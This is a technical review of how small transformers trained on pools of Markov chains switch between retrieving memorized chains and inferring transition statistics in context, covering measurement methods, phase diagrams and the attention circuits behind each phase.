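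The predictor a model follows can also depend on context length, so a score measured at one length may not hold at another. Park and colleagues found that, in one setting, the network mostly used unigram retrieval in short contexts and bigram inference in long ones. On shuffled contexts, its error first fell as the context grew, then leveled off and rose slightly.

### Proximity to the pool

Bigram inference and bigram retrieval can both have a shuffle score of one. To separate them, Park and colleagues draw a second set of random matrices, as large as the pool, and measure whether the network's implied matrix lies closer to the pool or to the new set:

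$$\text{proximity} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\left\langle 1 - \frac{\min_{T \in \text{pool}} \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\hat T)}{\min_{T \in \text{random set}} \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\hat T)}\right\rangle,\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

The sets must have equal size, because the nearest member of a larger set is closer on average. If the network's predictions don't favor the pool, the two minimum distances are about equal and the score is near zero. If the network reproduces a stored matrix exactly, the numerator is zero and the score is one.

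The test has to use unseen chains, because on a seen chain pure counting would look like retrieval. After 400 states, bigram inference produces a matrix about 0.08 nats from the true one, which is in the pool, while the nearest member of a random set is at least about 0.5 nats away. By this hand estimate, a network that had memorized nothing would score above 0.8. Park and colleagues describe the test in their main text with a chain that belongs to neither set, but their appendix defines the average over sequences from seen chains.

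Even there, retrieval can score well below one. Each of the ten rows of $\hat T$ comes from a separate sequence. On an unseen chain, retrieval favours one of several poorly fitting stored chains, and which one varies by chance from sequence to sequence. The rows may then come from different stored matrices, so no single stored matrix matches all of $\hat T$. Unigram retrieval in a large pool has a related problem, because it averages many stored chains and the average resembles none of them.

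| Predictor | Error on seen and unseen chains | Shuffle score | Proximity, unseen chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | differs | near 0 | high in small pools, lower in large ones |
| Bigram retrieval | differs | near 1, but can drop in very small pools | high, lower if rows come from different chains |
| Unigram inference | same | near 0 | near 0 |
| Bigram inference | same | near 1 | near 0 |

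Together, the two scores divide the combinations of pool size and training time into four regions, one for each predictor. A later section maps these regions.

### Distance to each reference predictor

A more direct approach is to compute all four reference predictions for the same contexts and measure how far the network is from each. Gibson and colleagues use

$$D(\hat\pi, \hat\pi_\theta) = \tfrac12 \big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta) \big\rangle_{\text{seen}} + \tfrac12 \big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta) \big\rangle_{\text{unseen}},$$

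where $\hat\pi$ is the reference prediction and $\hat\pi_\theta$ the network's, averaged over all positions in the sequence. Half of the measure has to come from unseen chains, because on a seen chain with a long context bigram retrieval and bigram inference both approach the true matrix. Park and colleagues compared the network with each predictor in both directions of the KL divergence and got very similar maps, which agreed with the regions from the shuffle and proximity scores.

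The two unigram predictors are hard to tell apart when the pool is large. Gibson and colleagues report that a network can appear close to both at once because both are close to the uniform distribution. Unigram inference approaches the stationary distribution, which for random ten-state chains is only about 0.05 nats from uniform. Unigram retrieval averages rows from the many chains whose state frequencies fit the context, and this average is also fairly close to uniform. An untrained network that predicts one tenth everywhere would therefore look like a good match for unigram inference, so the uniform distribution is worth including as a fifth candidate before assigning a network to a unigram phase.

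Wurgaft and colleagues, who worked with one memorizing predictor M and one generalizing predictor G, condense the comparison into a single number. With h for the network and d for a distance, either Euclidean or a symmetrized KL divergence, they define

$$r = \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}, \qquad d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r+1}{2}.$$

This relative distance is zero when the network matches the generalizing predictor and one when it matches the memorizing one. It is convenient for heat maps, but it is 0.5 both for an even mixture of the two predictors and for a network that is far from both and equally distant from them. Absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report, are needed to tell these cases apart. As the pool grows, M and G become more alike and the denominator shrinks, so a small error in measuring the network's distance to either one can produce a large change in $d_{\text{rel}}$.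 Wurgaft and colleagues did not test the measure on Markov chains, where it would have to handle four predictors.

### Fitting a mixture of the four predictors

Distances to the predictors give little information about a network whose predictions lie between them. In the worked example of the previous section, the probability of staying in state 2 was 0.50 under unigram inference, 0.75 under bigram inference and 0.89 under bigram retrieval. If a network predicts 0.82, that value could come from an even mixture of bigram inference and bigram retrieval, or from a mixture of 18% unigram inference and 82% bigram retrieval. Distinguishing these mixtures requires predictions on many different contexts.

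Park and colleagues call their solution linear interpolation of algorithms. They look for four weights $w_a$, one per predictor, that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,p_{\text{model}} - \sum_a w_a\, p_a\Big]^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

The weights must not be negative, since otherwise two poorly fitting predictors could cancel each other's errors. The fit uses squared error instead of KL divergence because squared error gave similar results wherever the fit was good and avoided numerical problems. The fit is computed on 300 independently chosen training chains and is repeated for each pool size and checkpoint.

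Park and colleagues then keep the weights, apply them to the four predictors on unseen chains and compare the result with the network's actual error. The weights predict much of how that error rises and falls during training, although the fit used no unseen chains. This test is quite demanding because bigram inference and bigram retrieval differ enormously on unseen chains, so a wrong split between them would be obvious. On seen chains, they differ by little more than the estimation noise in the counts.

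Park and colleagues also checked the fit itself:

- The remaining squared error is around 0.001 across pool sizes and training times. It rises to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases.
- The KL divergence between the network and the fitted mixture, in either direction, is very low inside the phases and slightly higher at the boundaries.
- They replaced the four predictors with four arbitrary ones: a frozen random transition matrix, a frozen stationary distribution, a rule that gives 0.2 to each even state, and a rule that always picks state 0. No phases appeared, and the weights stayed largely constant during training.
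- With all eight candidates in the fit, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight, and the four real predictors showed the same phases as before.

They judge the error small because the probabilities in a prediction sum to one. Comparing the error with the distance between the candidate predictors is a stricter test. On a seen chain with 400 states of context, the squared distance between bigram inference and bigram retrieval, summed over the ten next states, is about 0.016 by a hand estimate. If the reported error is summed in the same way, 0.001 is a small part of that distance and 0.005 is nearly a third. Describing a network as a mixture is therefore convincing inside a phase but less exact at the boundary between bigram inference and bigram retrieval.

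The controls show that the method does not produce phases from irrelevant predictors, but they can't rule out a fifth sensible predictor that nobody included. Park and colleagues tried a variant that retrieves a chain by its unigrams and predicts the chain's stationary distribution. It received a small weight in large pools, where it overlaps with unigram inference. When two candidates make nearly the same predictions, the fit has little basis for dividing the weight between them.

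The mixture always predicts a slightly higher error on unseen chains than the network has. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may use retrieval more on sequences from seen chains than on others, which a single set of mixture weights cannot represent. This is a hypothesis, but the weights do seem to vary with context length. At a pool size of 32, Park and colleagues describe networks that rely on bigram retrieval in short contexts and on unigram inference in longer ones. Fitting separate weights for several context lengths would be an easy improvement.

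Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the weights from a formula with three free constants instead of fitting them again at every stage of training. Across regression, classification and urn tasks, the calculated weight of the memorizing predictor had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the measured relative distance. They too fitted on seen tasks and left unseen ones for future work.

### Sampling long continuations

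Every measurement so far uses the network's next-state prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) argue in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that such measurements can miss real differences. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained, as here, on sequences from a randomly drawn process. Its predictions imply a distribution over possible processes, and a next-state prediction reflects only the average of that distribution.

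Suppose a two-state chain stays in its current state with an unknown probability that is the same for both states. One prior over this probability puts all its weight on 0.5, and another puts half on 0.1 and half on 0.9. Before any transitions are observed, both predict a stay with probability 0.5. After one observed stay, the first still predicts 0.5, while the second has nine tenths of its weight on 0.9 and predicts 0.82. An experiment that compared their predictions only before that observation would find no difference.

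Comparing predictions after every possible continuation would reveal it, but there are far too many continuations. Predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from Bayesian statistics that Aswadi and colleagues apply to these networks, samples them:

1. Start with a context, or with only a marker for the beginning of a sequence.
2. Draw the next state from the network's own prediction, append it, and repeat for several hundred steps.
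3. Count the transitions in the completed sequence, add one to each count, and normalize the rows to get a transition matrix.
4. Repeat many times. The collected matrices approximate the distribution over chains that the network's predictions imply.

The procedure estimates the implied prior when it starts from an empty sequence and the implied posterior when it starts from a context. It relies on a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and its transition counts, and every state keeps recurring, then generating the sequence is equivalent to drawing one transition matrix at random and running it. The transition frequencies in a long enough continuation therefore approximate that matrix.

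The two bigram strategies should give very different collections of transition matrices. Under bigram retrieval with a pool of four, each generated state is further evidence for the stored chain that made it likely, so every continuation ends up following one of the four matrices. Under bigram inference, each generated transition makes the same transition more likely later on, so each continuation settles on a new matrix, and these matrices spread over the whole Dirichlet distribution.

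Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a network trained on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Given a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered biases closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. They then trained networks on Markov chains, using nearly the same network design as Park and colleagues. The sequences had 1,024 states, and the pools ranged from 4 to 2,048 chains. For each context of eight states, they generated 128 continuations of 400 states. This takes about 819,000 network predictions for 16 contexts from seen chains, and the same number for unseen chains.

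To compare a recovered collection with a reference, they treat each matrix as a point with 100 coordinates and compute the squared energy distance

$$\mathcal{E}^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|U-V\| - \mathbb{E}\|U-U'\| - \mathbb{E}\|V-V'\|,$$

where U and U′ are independent draws from the recovered distribution and V and V′ from the reference. The distance is zero only if the two distributions agree. One reference is the pool, weighted by how well each chain fits the context, and the other is the Dirichlet distribution updated with the context's transition counts. A second measure, which compares the distributions along random one-dimensional projections, serves as a check.

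With four chains, the recovered prior matched the pool and the posterior matched the retrieval reference. Larger pools moved the posterior towards the inference reference. With eight chains, the posterior approached the inference reference during training and later returned to the retrieval reference. These results agree with the main patterns from next-state comparisons. Predictive Monte Carlo was more clearly useful on urns with twelve kinds of ball. With contexts of 16 draws, it showed a shift from memorizing to generalizing as the pool grew, while next-state comparison on the same contexts showed none. Aswadi and colleagues attribute the missing shift in next-state comparison to the short contexts, on which networks trained with 255 draws still predict much like the memorizing reference.

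Aswadi and colleagues' main caveat is that the theorem holds for an exact mixture of Markov chains, and a trained network only approximates one. They did not verify the theorem's conditions for their networks, and they know of no weaker conditions that would be enough for Markov chains. They argue that when the recovered distribution matches a known reference, the match is itself evidence that the result is valid. When it matches neither reference, there is no way to tell whether the network differs from both or the method has failed. In their regression task, the recovered distribution matched neither reference on contexts from unseen tasks with a pool of eight.

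The match was also looser for Markov chains than for the other tasks. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a network of about 100,000 weights must track a matrix with 90 free numbers, while a similar network in the urn task tracks only 11. Their reference distributions also leave out the information in the first state, which is one of only eight contributions to the likelihood in such a short context.

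The short continuations probably add to the problem. Each state occurs only about 40 times in 400 steps, so the estimated transition matrix would be noisy even if the network followed a stored chain perfectly. By a hand calculation, the estimate would lie about 0.4 from the true matrix in Euclidean distance, nearly a third of the typical distance of 1.3 between two random matrices. Longer continuations would reduce this noise, and because the networks were trained on sequences of 1,024 states, the continuations could be more than twice as long.

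### Behaviour and mechanism

All of these tests examine only the network's outputs, and different circuits can produce the same outputs. Gibson and colleagues built a small network that could not form a statistical induction head, the obvious explanation for a close match to bigram inference. It averaged information about pairs of states into a single vector and decoded that vector, which is how their transformers carry out retrieval. The network still approximated bigram inference when the pool was very large and the vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry of the transition matrix. They also forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to weight all positions equally, which rules out an induction head. With a width of about 100, the transformer still went through all four phases. A good fit to bigram inference therefore doesn't show which circuit does the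 counting. Identifying the circuit requires looking at the attention patterns and intervening on the network's internal signals.

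## Mapping the winner by pool size and training time

Park and colleagues trained networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 chains, ran these tests at many points during training, and recorded which reference predictor fitted best each time. The results form a phase diagram, in which each phase is a region of pool sizes and training times where one predictor describes the network best.

### The layout of the map

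The diagram has training steps on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale from about 10 to 100,000, and pool size on the vertical axis, doubling from one row to the next. Unigram inference fills a strip on the left that spans nearly every pool size and ends after a few hundred steps.

To the right of the strip, the outcome depends on the pool size. Small pools, at the bottom, lead to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval. Large pools, at the top, lead to unigram inference and then abruptly to bigram inference. The border between these two inference phases is almost vertical, because bigram inference appears after roughly 600 steps whatever the pool size. Park and colleagues found that this time barely changes across a 32-fold range of pool sizes, and Gibson and colleagues also found no dependence on pool size above the first threshold.

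The larger the pool, the later in training bigram retrieval takes over from bigram inference. For the largest pools, it does not take over before the run ends.

The regions for unigram inference, unigram retrieval and bigram inference meet at a single point on the map, which Gibson and colleagues call the triple point. The pool size at this point is the first threshold, above which a network reaches bigram inference at some time in training.

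| Pool size | First few hundred steps | Next | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | unigram inference | unigram retrieval, briefly | bigram retrieval |
| 64 | unigram inference | bigram inference | bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | unigram inference | bigram inference | bigram inference |

In all of Park and colleagues' experiments, a unigram predictor appeared before any bigram predictor. The top row of the map, at K = 2,048, shows the same order that Edelman and colleagues saw with an unlimited supply of chains.

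### Three pools through training

With a pool of four chains, the network soon learns to recognize each chain from its state frequencies and then, with more training, from its transitions. The network's error on seen chains falls early and keeps falling, while its error on unseen chains rises.

Park and colleagues tracked the weights of their fitted mixture for a pool of 64, which lies close to the border. Unigram inference has most of the weight at first, then bigram inference suddenly replaces it. Bigram retrieval starts to gain weight after about 1,000 steps and slowly overtakes bigram inference over the rest of the run. In a separate run with the same pool size and a single attention head, the dominant predictor was unigram inference at step 189, bigram inference at step 855 and bigram retrieval at step 110,133. The sudden move to bigram inference therefore happens within the first 1%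 of training, and the shift to retrieval takes much of the rest.

With a pool of 128, the errors on seen and unseen chains drop together near step 600. The error on seen chains then keeps falling slowly while the error on unseen chains rises, a pattern called transient generalization. Park and colleagues attribute it to bigram retrieval, which has a lower loss on the training chains but takes longer to learn. A later section covers how long this reversal takes and when it doesn't happen.

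The fitted weights that Park and colleagues show for K = 128 come from a network with learned position embeddings, where training sets a separate vector for each position. Their standard network instead uses rotary position encoding, which builds the distance between two positions into the attention scores. In the network with learned embeddings, unigram retrieval takes over after the early stage and lasts a long time, and both bigram predictors gain weight only much later. The standard network follows a different route at the same pool size.

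With 2,048 chains, bigram inference appears at about the usual time, but bigram retrieval does not noticeably emerge before training ends at step 107,978. Whether retrieval would emerge in a longer run depends on the second threshold.

The error on unseen chains gives a quick description of the whole sweep:

| Pool size | Error on unseen chains as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| 4 | rises |
| 8 | rises, falls, then rises again |
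| 16 | rises, then falls |
| 64 and 128 | falls, then rises |
| 2,048 | falls and stays low |

The pattern at pools of 8 and 16 chains suggests that a fall in this error doesn't always mean the network has begun bigram inference. Park and colleagues place transient generalization at pools of roughly 32 to 1,024 chains. At smaller pools, the error can fall for other reasons, such as the network switching from a poorly matched stored chain to the state frequencies in the context.

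### One map, several thresholds

Park and colleagues also measured how error varies with pool size at step 839, shortly after bigram inference appears. The error on seen chains rises slightly with pool size because there are more chains to tell apart. The error on unseen chains falls slowly up to K = 64 and then drops abruptly. Above 64, the two errors are nearly equal.

The slice gives a threshold of 64, but a later slice would give a larger one. By the end of the run, networks with pools of up to about 1,024 have started drifting back to retrieval, so some pools that looked well above the threshold at step 839 no longer do. Park and colleagues point out that the threshold rises with training for this reason. They also plotted the best performance on unseen chains that each network reached at any checkpoint, and this again gave 64. That curve shows whether a network generalized at any point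 in training, so the final checkpoint is needed to see whether it still does.

Even the figure of 64 is approximate. The paper's list of findings puts the start of transient generalization at K = 32, while its fitted weights show no clearly dominant bigram inference phase at K = 64. Because the pool size doubles from one run to the next, the border is known only to within a factor of two. The weights also change gradually, so the border's location depends on how much bigram inference counts as a phase.

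### The 2026 reproductions

Gibson and colleagues reproduced all four phases with their own code, shorter sequences and training runs of a million steps. The phases appear as plateaus in their training loss. With a small pool, the loss flattens briefly near the unigram retrieval loss and then converges to the bigram retrieval loss. With a large pool, it drops steeply to the bigram inference loss. With a middle-sized pool, it makes the same drop, stays near the bigram inference loss for a time and then falls further towards the bigram retrieval loss.

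The network's distance to each reference predictor leads to the same conclusion. At almost every pool size, the network starts out closest to unigram inference. With small pools, it then moves directly to retrieval. With intermediate pools, it uses bigram inference temporarily before moving to retrieval, and with large pools, it continues to use bigram inference.

They then redrew the map using only the network's attention patterns. They measured how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding state, how strongly the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and how many positions each layer spreads its attention over. Attention to the preceding state rises sharply on entry to either bigram phase. The two phases differ in the second layer, where attention is selective under bigram inference and diffuse under bigram retrieval.

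This agreement supports three of the four borders. The attention measures cannot locate the fourth, between unigram inference and unigram retrieval, because the first layer spreads its attention widely in both. That border is based only on the predictions, which barely distinguish the two unigram predictors when the pool is large.

Gibson and colleagues estimate the first threshold at about 94 chains, between Park and colleagues' rows for 64 and 128. They estimate the second at about 7,000, well outside both sweeps.

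Aswadi and colleagues (July 2026) found transient generalization with a pool of only eight Markov chains, judging by the chains that the networks implied in long sampled continuations. This result does not place the first threshold at eight, because they chose that pool for their plot as the one where transient generalization was most pronounced, and they trained with one random seed. They also compared the network with only two references, both of which use transitions, so they had no reference for a network that used only unigrams.

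Such a network would probably look like a generalizing one. If its continuations all imply a nearly uniform transition matrix, I estimate from a rough hand calculation that its squared energy distance would be about 0.5 or less to the generalizing reference and about 1.4 or more to a single stored matrix. Part of the early closeness to the generalizing reference could therefore come from unigram inference. Checking this would require adding a unigram reference to the comparison or testing the network on shuffled contexts.

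### Why the borders do not line up

The studies report different borders partly because they plot different quantities. For example, *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, also in the table, maps pool size against network width at a fixed training time.

| | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues | Aswadi and colleagues | *Markov Chain Estimation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States per chain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30, with sparse rows |
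| Sequence length | 512 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| States read per training step | about 66,000 | about 33,000 | about 131,000 | 500,000 |
| Training steps | 107,978 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Context length behind the map | 400 | all positions up to 256 | 8 | last 20 positions |
| Where inference shows | from K = 64 | from K ≈ 94 | temporarily at K = 8 | large pools, width above 32 |

The same step number on two maps can mark quite different stages of learning. Each of Aswadi and colleagues' steps covers four times as many states as one of Gibson and colleagues' steps, and the optimizer settings differ too.

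Pool sizes are also hard to compare directly. Park and colleagues' chains were not equally common, so their threshold of 64 corresponds to about 32 equally common chains, roughly a third of Gibson and colleagues' 94.

Sequence length may explain some of this gap. The average excess loss of bigram inference falls from about 0.20 nats per prediction in sequences of 256 states to about 0.10 in sequences of 1,024, so longer training sequences reduce the advantage of retrieval. Across the three studies, generalization also appeared at smaller pool sizes when sequences were longer. But the studies differ in several other ways, so these three results can't establish the cause.

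Changes to the network move the border even when the data stay the same. Park and colleagues' threshold rose from 64 to 256 with learned position embeddings. It fell to 32 when they shrank the hidden layer of each MLP block from four times the network's width to a quarter of it. The highest and lowest of these thresholds differ by a factor of eight, more than the difference between the main results of Park and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues.

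*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* covers pools of 1 to 10,000 chains and widths of 8 to 512, with every network trained for 10,000 steps. Networks trained on small pools memorize the chains, especially if the networks are wide, and their loss on unseen chains rises. Wide networks trained on large pools learn to count transitions. Narrow networks trained on large pools do neither, and their loss stops improving on both training chains and new ones.

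None of the four phases corresponds to this region of failure, which extends up to a width of 32. Each chain in this study has 30 rows with 29 free probabilities each, or 870 in total, compared with 90 for the ten-state chains. Each row also has a few likely successors and many improbable ones. By a hand calculation, knowing the transition matrix improves on uniform guessing by about 1.7 nats per prediction, compared with 0.4 for the ten-state chains. Neither the pool sizes nor the losses can be compared directly with those in the other maps.

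Park and colleagues also found at first that small networks failed to generalize when every network trained for 10,000 steps. When they instead gave every width the same estimated amount of computation, small networks trained for many more steps and this size threshold disappeared. Narrow networks then reached bigram inference at smaller pool sizes than wide ones. A map made at 10,000 steps therefore does not separate the effect of width from how far each network has progressed in training.

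### Context length as a third axis

A network may use different predictors at the start and end of a sequence. Each map above fixes or averages over context length, so it shows how the winning predictor varies with pool size and training time, but not with context length.

On chains seen in training, bigram retrieval has its largest advantage over bigram inference early in the sequence, when inference has few transitions to count. It would therefore make sense for a network to adopt retrieval at those positions first.

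On an unseen chain, the K = 32 networks that use bigram retrieval in short contexts and unigram inference in long ones have an error that first rises and then falls as the context gets longer. Park and colleagues call this rise early ascent. The same pattern appears at K = 16 after 26,357 steps.

The error rises while the network retrieves a wrong stored chain, and it falls when the network relies more on the context's state frequencies, which are correct for any chain. Even after the error falls, the network predicts only slightly better than it did with almost no context, because state frequencies alone improve little on a uniform guess. A test with contexts of 20 states and a test with contexts of 400 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether more context helps.

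Another mixture uses unigram retrieval in short contexts and bigram inference in long ones, which limits the benefit of shuffled context. While the network relies on state frequencies, a longer shuffled context helps it choose among the stored chains, and its error falls. Once it starts counting transitions, a longer shuffled context moves its estimate closer to a wrong transition matrix, so the error stops falling and rises slightly.

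Park and colleagues compare their Markov-chain result to earlier findings that examples with incorrect labels can still improve a language model's answers, but only up to a point. In their account, the incorrect examples help the model recognize a task it already knows, and they stop helping when the model starts to learn the task from the examples. The result shows that two competing predictors are enough to produce such a limit, but not whether the same thing happens in language models.

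A test can also miss a phase because of its context length. When the pool is large, retrieval and inference make nearly the same predictions in short contexts, so Aswadi and colleagues' comparison of next-state predictions, which used contexts of eight states, can barely distinguish them. Contexts of 400 states distinguish them well on unseen chains but miss any predictor that the network uses only near the start of the context.

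### Reading a map

On a logarithmic time axis from 10 to 100,000 steps, the first 1,000 steps take up half the width of the map but only 1% of training. The unigram phase, which lasts a few hundred steps, therefore looks longer than the drift from bigram inference to bigram retrieval, which may take tens of thousands. Durations should be read from the axis labels, not judged by width.

Checkpoint spacing limits the detail near the map's left edge, early in training. Aswadi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. That is enough to track a slow drift, but it gives only three checkpoints by step 600, around when Park and colleagues' networks switched to bigram inference. A brief unigram retrieval phase could fall between two checkpoints. Logarithmic spacing covers the early steps better, and a few extra checkpoints around the sudden drop help show when it happened.

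Random seeds matter most near the border. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds at K = 94. Some developed bigram inference early, others had not reached it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. At this pool size, a map with one run per cell shows only one of two possible outcomes. Averaging the runs can also mislead, because a cell split evenly between the two groups would look like a mixture that hardly any single network uses. The number of seeds that reach bigram inference is a better summary for cells near the border.

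Gibson and colleagues plot bigram inference against pool size for 16 seeds, with the curves shifted sideways to line up because each seed has its own threshold. The steep rise at the threshold therefore shows that each seed switches sharply, but not how closely the seeds agree on the pool size at which they switch. Park and colleagues average each error over 30 test chains, which reduces measurement noise but not the differences between training runs.

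The colours on the map also show only which predictor dominates the output. Park and colleagues suggest that networks with pools below 64 might be able to form the circuit for bigram inference, but that retrieval develops first. They also ask whether the circuit remains, unused, after retrieval takes over. Predictions alone cannot settle either question.

A network can switch predictors without any visible sign in the training loss. In the K = 128 network with learned position embeddings, the error on seen chains declines smoothly while the fitted weights move from one predictor to another. With 400 states of context, switching completely from bigram inference to bigram retrieval lowers the error on a seen chain by at most about 0.08 nats but raises the error on an unseen chain by at least 0.4 nats, so the training loss improves slightly while the network stops generalizing.

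## Tracing the circuits for retrieval and inference

A circuit is a set of blocks in a network, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each of the four phases by cutting connections in trained networks and measuring how much the predictions changed.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any block is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier block. Each vector counts as a connection, or edge, from the block that wrote it to the block that receives it. The two-layer network has 15 edges. Gibson and colleagues divided the attention blocks further because queries and keys can depend on different sources. They also split the second attention block's output into the parts that originate in the state embedding, the first attention block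 and the first MLP block. The finer graph has 23 edges.

To test an edge, they ran the network on 512 sequences and stored the vector the edge carried. On a second run, they replaced this vector with its average over the batch and left every other edge alone. The receiving block still gets a typical input from that source, but the input no longer varies with the sequence. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions measures the edge's importance.

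They kept the edges whose normalized importance exceeded 0.25. Cutting edges one at a time can miss important ones, because two edges may carry the same information, and cutting either one alone then changes little. So they also cut all the discarded edges at once and checked whether the remaining circuit still reproduced the network's predictions. They then tried adding and removing individual edges, which changed three of the four circuits by one or two edges.

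They traced the two inference circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the two retrieval circuits in one trained on 32.

| Circuit | First attention block | First MLP block | Second attention block | Second MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | averages the whole context | turns state frequencies into a prediction | not needed | not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | averages the whole context | combines state frequencies with the current state | minor extra path | helps retrieve the stored row |
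| Bigram inference | attends to the preceding state | embeds the pair of states | attends to successors of the current state | turns their frequencies into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | attends to the preceding state | embeds the pair of states | averages the whole context | decodes the average together with the current state |

Both bigram circuits use both attention blocks, and in a variant with only one layer, Gibson and colleagues found neither bigram phase.

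### Circuits that use state frequencies

In the unigram inference circuit, the first attention block averages the value vectors with nearly equal weight on every position, so its output encodes how often each state occurred. The first MLP block converts this average into scores for the next state. Cutting the edges that carry the current state has a negligible effect, as expected, because unigram inference doesn't use the current state.

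Unigram retrieval starts from the same average, but the first MLP block also receives the current state, and the two MLP blocks together produce the matching row of a stored matrix. The network uses the frequencies to identify the chain instead of copying them into the prediction.

### The statistical induction head

The induction head carries out bigram inference in three steps on the sequence A A A B B A A A A, where the last A is the current state.

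1. At each position, the first attention block attends to the preceding state and writes a copy of it into a separate part of that position's vector. Position 4 now holds B as its own state and A as its predecessor.
2. At the last position, the second attention block compares the current state with the predecessor stored at every position. Positions 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 have A as their predecessor, so they match.
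3. The block averages the states at the matching positions. These are five A's and one B, so the estimated probability of A is 5/6.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the output of such a head as

$$\hat p(j) = \frac{|\{t : x_{t-1} = i,\; x_t = j\}|}{|\{t : x_{t-1} = i\}|},$$

where i is the current state. This is bigram inference without pseudo-counts, which would lower the estimate in the example from 5/6 to 3/4. An MLP block after the head can make this kind of correction and convert the frequencies into the logarithms that the softmax needs.

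The copies must not interfere with one another, so the network needs room for the current states, the predecessors and the averaged successors. With ten states, these take up at most 30 of its 64 dimensions.

The formula assumes that the second block ignores every position that doesn't match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs weights for a two-layer transformer that approach this ideal as the attention scores grow, even for chains whose next state depends on several previous ones. This proves that the circuit can exist, but not that training finds it. A real head has finite scores, so it gives some weight to positions that don't match.

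A little of this leakage can help. Suppose a match adds β to the attention score, so that a matching position gets $e^\beta$ times the weight of any other. If $m_i$ of the n positions match, and $u_j$ is the number of times state j occurs at the positions that don't, the head predicts

$$\hat p(j) = \frac{m_{ij} + e^{-\beta} u_j}{m_i + e^{-\beta}(n - m_i)}.$$

The leaked weight acts like pseudo-counts that follow the state frequencies. In a context of 256 states with 26 matches, a β of about 3.1 adds ten pseudo-counts in total, as many as bigram inference does. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* likewise describes soft matching as a smoothed estimate over partial matches. At β = 0 the head attends to all positions equally, so the formula reduces to the overall state frequencies, which is unigram inference.

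The circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced differs from this textbook version only in the inputs to the second attention block. Its queries, keys and values all come mainly from the first MLP block, whereas the textbook version forms the query directly from the state embedding and the keys from the output of the first attention block. An induction head doesn't need this extra step, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP block may clean up the pair of states or map it to a more convenient form. The computation is equivalent, so the attention pattern looks the same either way.

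### The task recognition head

Bigram retrieval begins the same way, with the first attention block supplying the preceding state. But the second attention block doesn't search for matches. It averages over the whole context, and Gibson and colleagues call the resulting circuit a task recognition head. In their notation, written with the states used here,

$$\varphi_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \lambda(x_{s-1}, x_s), \qquad \hat p = \psi(x_t, \varphi_t).$$

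The first attention and MLP blocks compute λ, an embedding of each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention block averages these embeddings into the task vector φ. The second MLP block, ψ, computes the prediction from φ and the current state. An induction head attends to different positions depending on the current state, whereas the task recognition head makes one summary of the sequence that can be used for any row of the transition matrix.

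This only works if the pair embedding is nonlinear. A linear embedding would be a sum of a term for the preceding state and a term for the current one, $A e_{x_{s-1}} + B e_{x_s}$, where $e_j$ is a vector with a one for state j and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over a long sequence gives

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_s \left(A e_{x_{s-1}} + B e_{x_s}\right) \approx (A + B)\, f,$$

where f lists the frequencies of the states. The information about which state followed which has disappeared.

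The two chains from the worked example of the reference predictors illustrate the loss. Chain A stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and chain B with probability 0.2, and both visit states 1 and 2 equally often. Any linear embedding of two neighbouring states therefore has the same long-run average under both chains. An embedding that is one if the two states are equal and zero if they differ has a long-run average of 0.9 under chain A and 0.2 under chain B, which is enough to tell them apart. An MLP block can compute this embedding with one neuron per state that becomes active only when both inputs are that state. Attention alone can't, because it adds up value vectors. The retrieval circuit therefore depends on the first MLP block, while an induction head can do without it because it gets its nonlinearity from the matching step.

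A nonlinear embedding can store the log transition probabilities that Bayesian retrieval needs. Let λ have one coordinate per stored chain, equal to $\ln T^{(k)}_{ij}$ for the pair (i, j). Averaging λ over the context's transitions and multiplying by their number gives each chain's log-likelihood, apart from the contribution of the first state. For the context 1 1 1 2 2 2, with four stays and one switch, the average is −0.545 for chain A and −1.332 for chain B. Multiplying the difference by the five transitions gives log-odds of 3.94, or odds of about 51 to 1, which gives chain A the weight of 0.981 found earlier.

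When the pool has more chains than the residual stream has dimensions (64), a trained network must use a more compact code than this. Whether retrieval eventually returns depends partly on how many chains such a code can hold.

### Does the averaged vector identify the chain?

Gibson and colleagues tested this in four ways. They recorded the output of the second attention block on many sequences and projected the vectors onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. With a pool of 64, the vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters, one per chain, later. They saw such clusters for pools of up to 128. However, distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and the clusters alone don't show whether the network uses them.

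They also estimated the mutual information between the task vector and the identity of the chain, which is the number of bits the vector carries about the chain. For $K$ equally likely chains, the maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 7 bits for 128 chains. The estimate rose towards this limit during training. To calculate it, they gave the first MLP block all 100 possible pairs of states, recorded the embeddings, and worked out how the average embedding would vary over sequences of 128 states from each chain.

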